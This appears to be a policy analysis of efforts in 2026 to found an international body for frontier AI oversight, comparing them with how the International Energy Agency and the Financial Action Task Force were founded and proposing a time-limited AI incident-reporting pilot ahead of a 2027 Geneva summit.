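On 23 November Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework within a year for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would cover testing, transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Three days earlier Gill, his technology envoy, had explained that countries would use it to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. The hosts' closing declaration contained no firm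 funding, and there was no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

Finland's foreign ministry also commissioned a group of experts to study AI, but not to design the institution. Their task was to examine Finland's own security and international position, according to the ministry's *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*. Their report, published at the end of November, advises Finland to offer sites for data centres in return for investment in research. It also proposes a special ambassador to the big AI companies and secure computing shared with other states near the front line, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *芬蘭搶AI籌碼 專家籲用地換研發投資、小國共組安全算力*.

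Between September and late November, support for the Finnish and Norwegian appeal grew from 20 states to 32. Over the same weeks, however, the proposals governments were discussing shrank from an institution that could enable verification to a voluntary framework and a meeting of experts.

### Two bodies founded in months

A former chief of staff of the OECD argues in IPS Journal that governments can found a body quickly when they want to. In past crises, member states worked out what a new body had to do without waiting for the perfect institutional arrangement. Examples include the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Financial Action Task Force. The writer argues that governments should do the same for AI by starting with the body's functions and then giving it the experts and budget to carry them out.

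The International Energy Agency (IEA) was a response to the oil embargo that Arab producers began in October 1973. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed joint action by oil-consuming countries that December, and thirteen of them met in Washington in February 1974. France would not take part in the follow-up, so the other twelve drafted an agreement. Sixteen countries signed it on 18 November 1974, eleven months after Kissinger's proposal. The members promised to hold emergency oil reserves and to share supplies in a severe shortage.

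The signatories applied the agreement provisionally from the day they signed it, more than a year before it formally entered into force in January 1976, once enough of them had completed their domestic procedures. The OECD had also agreed to house the new agency, which gave it a legal home and experienced staff nearby. Officials of the consuming governments wrote the agreement without negotiating with oil exporters or poorer oil-importing countries, and they held no public consultation.

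The Financial Action Task Force started even faster, because it needed no treaty. G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight money laundering, and eight other countries and the European Commission joined. More than 130 officials and specialists from finance ministries, police forces and banking supervisors worked on its first report. By April 1990 they had written forty recommendations, on matters such as identifying bank customers and reporting suspicious payments. The task force consulted experts seriously, but nearly all of them worked for the founding governments.

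| | International Energy Agency | Financial Action Task Force | Institution in the 2026 appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 months from first meeting to signature | Created at one summit, first rules 9 months later | Not founded |
| States | 16 | 15 and the European Commission | 32 and the European Commission support exploring it |
| Who was consulted | Officials of consuming countries | Over 130 officials and specialists | No consultation announced |
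| American role | Proposed it | Co-founded it | Has not signed |
| Host | OECD | OECD | Undecided |

### Does the comparison hold?

The two cases show that a small group can found a useful body in under a year without asking the public. WAICO's founders took about the same time from proposal to signature. But the founders in 1974 and 1989 already controlled most of what they wanted to manage. The IEA's members shared their own oil, and the task force's members supervised many of the world's largest banks. By contrast, the United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so the 32 states behind the appeal would be writing rules mainly for other countries' companies.

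They do have customers those companies want. Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Financial Action Task Force used a similar method in 2000, when it published a list of 15 uncooperative countries and territories. Many changed their laws because they feared losing access to foreign banks. The method could work for AI if the whole European Union joined in, but it would be risky, because Europe would lose useful models if the companies withdrew and Washington might retaliate.

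American support may be the more important difference. The United States led the founding of the IEA and helped to found the task force, but it has turned down even an informal G7 group on AI. The IPS Journal essay also praises the OECD framework that produced a 15 per cent minimum tax on companies, but then describes how that agreement unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States. The example unintentionally shows how much American support matters. Governments also took five years to reach the tax agreement, setting up the framework in 2016 and agreeing the rate in 2021.

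Another difficulty, according to the essay, is that few countries have an AI official equivalent to a banking supervisor, and international committees of banking supervisors work well because their members do roughly the same job at home. This is a fair point. The AI safety institutes come closer to that role than the essay suggests, but most of them cannot order a company to do anything.

### What consultation might prevent

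The best argument for slowing down is what happened after the two quick foundings. The IEA's founders designed its oil-sharing system for an embargo, to apply when supplies fell by at least 7 per cent. During the Iranian revolution in 1979 the shortage was smaller, but buyers panicked and prices more than doubled. The members never activated the system. Broader consultation might not have revealed the flaw, since nearly everybody in 1974 was thinking about embargoes, but it would have been worth asking oil traders.

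The task force's case is clearer. Seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its members adopted new rules on terrorist financing, one of which described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse. Some governments then used the rule to justify restrictions on charities and campaign groups they disliked. The task force removed the description in 2016, after years of pressure from non-profits. Nobody had consulted the non-profits in 2001, when they could have warned that governments might misuse the rule.

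A body for frontier AI could go wrong in similar ways, because its supporters disagree about its purpose. OpenAI wants one that can coordinate a slowdown, the scientists want standards for containing dangerous systems, and Canada wants tests before release. Each purpose requires different powers and staff. The advice to begin with the body's functions is sensible, but this disagreement makes it hard to follow.

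So far, the people best placed to settle the dispute come mostly from the industry. According to the IPS Journal essay, when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry apart from government representatives. The invited guests who spoke included no women and no one from civil society or a developing country. The essay adds that the Council could not properly discuss AI's effects on jobs and inequality because its mandate is peace and security. Company executives should speak, but a council that hears almost only from them will tend to define the problem as one their companies can solve.

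Small states have more practical worries. In Bridgetown, Mottley complained that they often have no say in rules that affect them. She agreed that a company should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. Neither liability nor an emergency cutoff for buyers appears in the main 2026 appeals. Both ideas, which came from a country with no frontier developer, would be useful in a mandate.

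States that had no part in writing the rules may also refuse to follow them. This is a serious risk for rules on where companies may train or host models, because one unwilling country can undermine the rules. It matters less for testing, since a few governments can test the models sold in their own countries. But consultation would probably not win over the US government. Trump has blamed the demands for regulation on a conspiracy, and the White House's objection to the French plan was not that too few people had been consulted.

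Drafters can start from the submissions to the Geneva Dialogue and the results of the red lines workshops. But the Dialogue's form had no question about the powers of an oversight body, so drafters would still have to ask about those.

Governments might reasonably spend six months on consultation, as for the Geneva Dialogue, and eight months on drafting, as for the UN's scientific panel. If they began in January 2027, they would have a text around the end of February 2028. Altman and Pachocki expected in June that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Governments have time to consult before then, but not to wait another year before starting. A treaty would still need ratification before taking effect, unless the signatories applied it provisionally, as the IEA's did.

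### A pilot with an end date

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested at the October meeting that interested countries could begin sooner by piloting a system for reporting AI incidents, including near misses. The pilot would test ways to share the information securely, and countries could move towards a wider framework once they had seen what worked. Wong's model is aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes.

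American aviation also shows why a trial is useful. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, invited pilots and others to report safety problems. It soon concluded that they would report more freely to a body that could not punish them, and the space agency NASA has run the system since 1976. AI companies would similarly fear regulators, as well as competitors and lawsuits. Governments would have to decide what counts as a near miss, who may read the reports and when to publish them. Wong stressed secure sharing, while the 400 scientists want the registry to become public eventually. A system could do both by publishing the lessons first and the company's name later.

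Most of the incidents worth reporting would come from American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed the Paris Call, so they might take part even if the US government does not, but it could stop them. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA. Poorer countries would need help to use the warnings. Low-income countries have six computer security incident response teams between them, compared with 500 in high-income countries, Gill told reporters before the Bridgetown summit.

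A pilot could easily become another voluntary step with no lasting result. To prevent this, its founders could give it a fixed term, as CERN's founders did with the provisional council. The pilot should close at the end of that term unless its members vote to renew it, so that they have to decide whether it has worked. If it continued by default, they could easily ignore a review. Members could agree at the start on what would count as success, for instance that most frontier developers had reported at least one serious incident and that another developer had changed its practice as a result.

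The Financial Action Task Force began in much this way. Its founders gave it a limited term, and its members renewed it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2019. The renewals gave members regular chances to change its mandate, which they expanded from money laundering to include the financing of terrorism and nuclear proliferation. Its history also suggests that provisional bodies seldom close, so a weak design accepted as temporary is likely to last a long time.

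Consultation could run alongside the pilot, so that people comment on a working system and its first reports, which is easier than commenting on an abstract proposal. To connect the two, the founders would have to promise to answer the main criticisms before they vote on renewal. Powers to inspect companies or order a slowdown should wait for that vote, because mistakes in using them are harder to correct than a mistake in a reporting form. For example, a government that has let foreign inspectors into its data centres under a bad agreement cannot take back what they learned.

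### What the 2027 summit in Geneva could decide

Switzerland will host the next AI summit. The Swiss communications office told a workshop in May 2026 that it was aiming for the second quarter of 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Officials wanted more continuity in the summit series and were considering how to make it more permanent without duplicating the UN's Dialogue. Participants from five regions asked for travel money, visa help, and a public register of promises with a deadline and a responsible party for each. The North American group also wanted civil society to help set the agenda, and the hosts to show how they had used its suggestions.

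The workshop took place four months before the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and the Swiss had left the summit's scope open, so they could still put the institution on the agenda. Summits cannot bind anybody, but ministers in Geneva could start the incident-reporting pilot, choose a host for it and set its end date. They could also ask a named group to consult on the mandate of a permanent body and publish a draft. The small standing team that Velasco and colleagues recommended for the summits could keep track of the pilot and the consultation. None of this would need a treaty or American consent, but a few governments would have to pay for it.

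Other meetings will compete to address the same subject. EU leaders return to AI on 5 February, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, and the UN's second Dialogue meets in New York in May. Guterres's deadline for a common framework falls in November. Britain chairs the G20 throughout 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to discuss AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The G20 would be a good place to take a draft from Geneva because the United States, China and India all belong to it, but it works by consensus, so any of them could block the draft.
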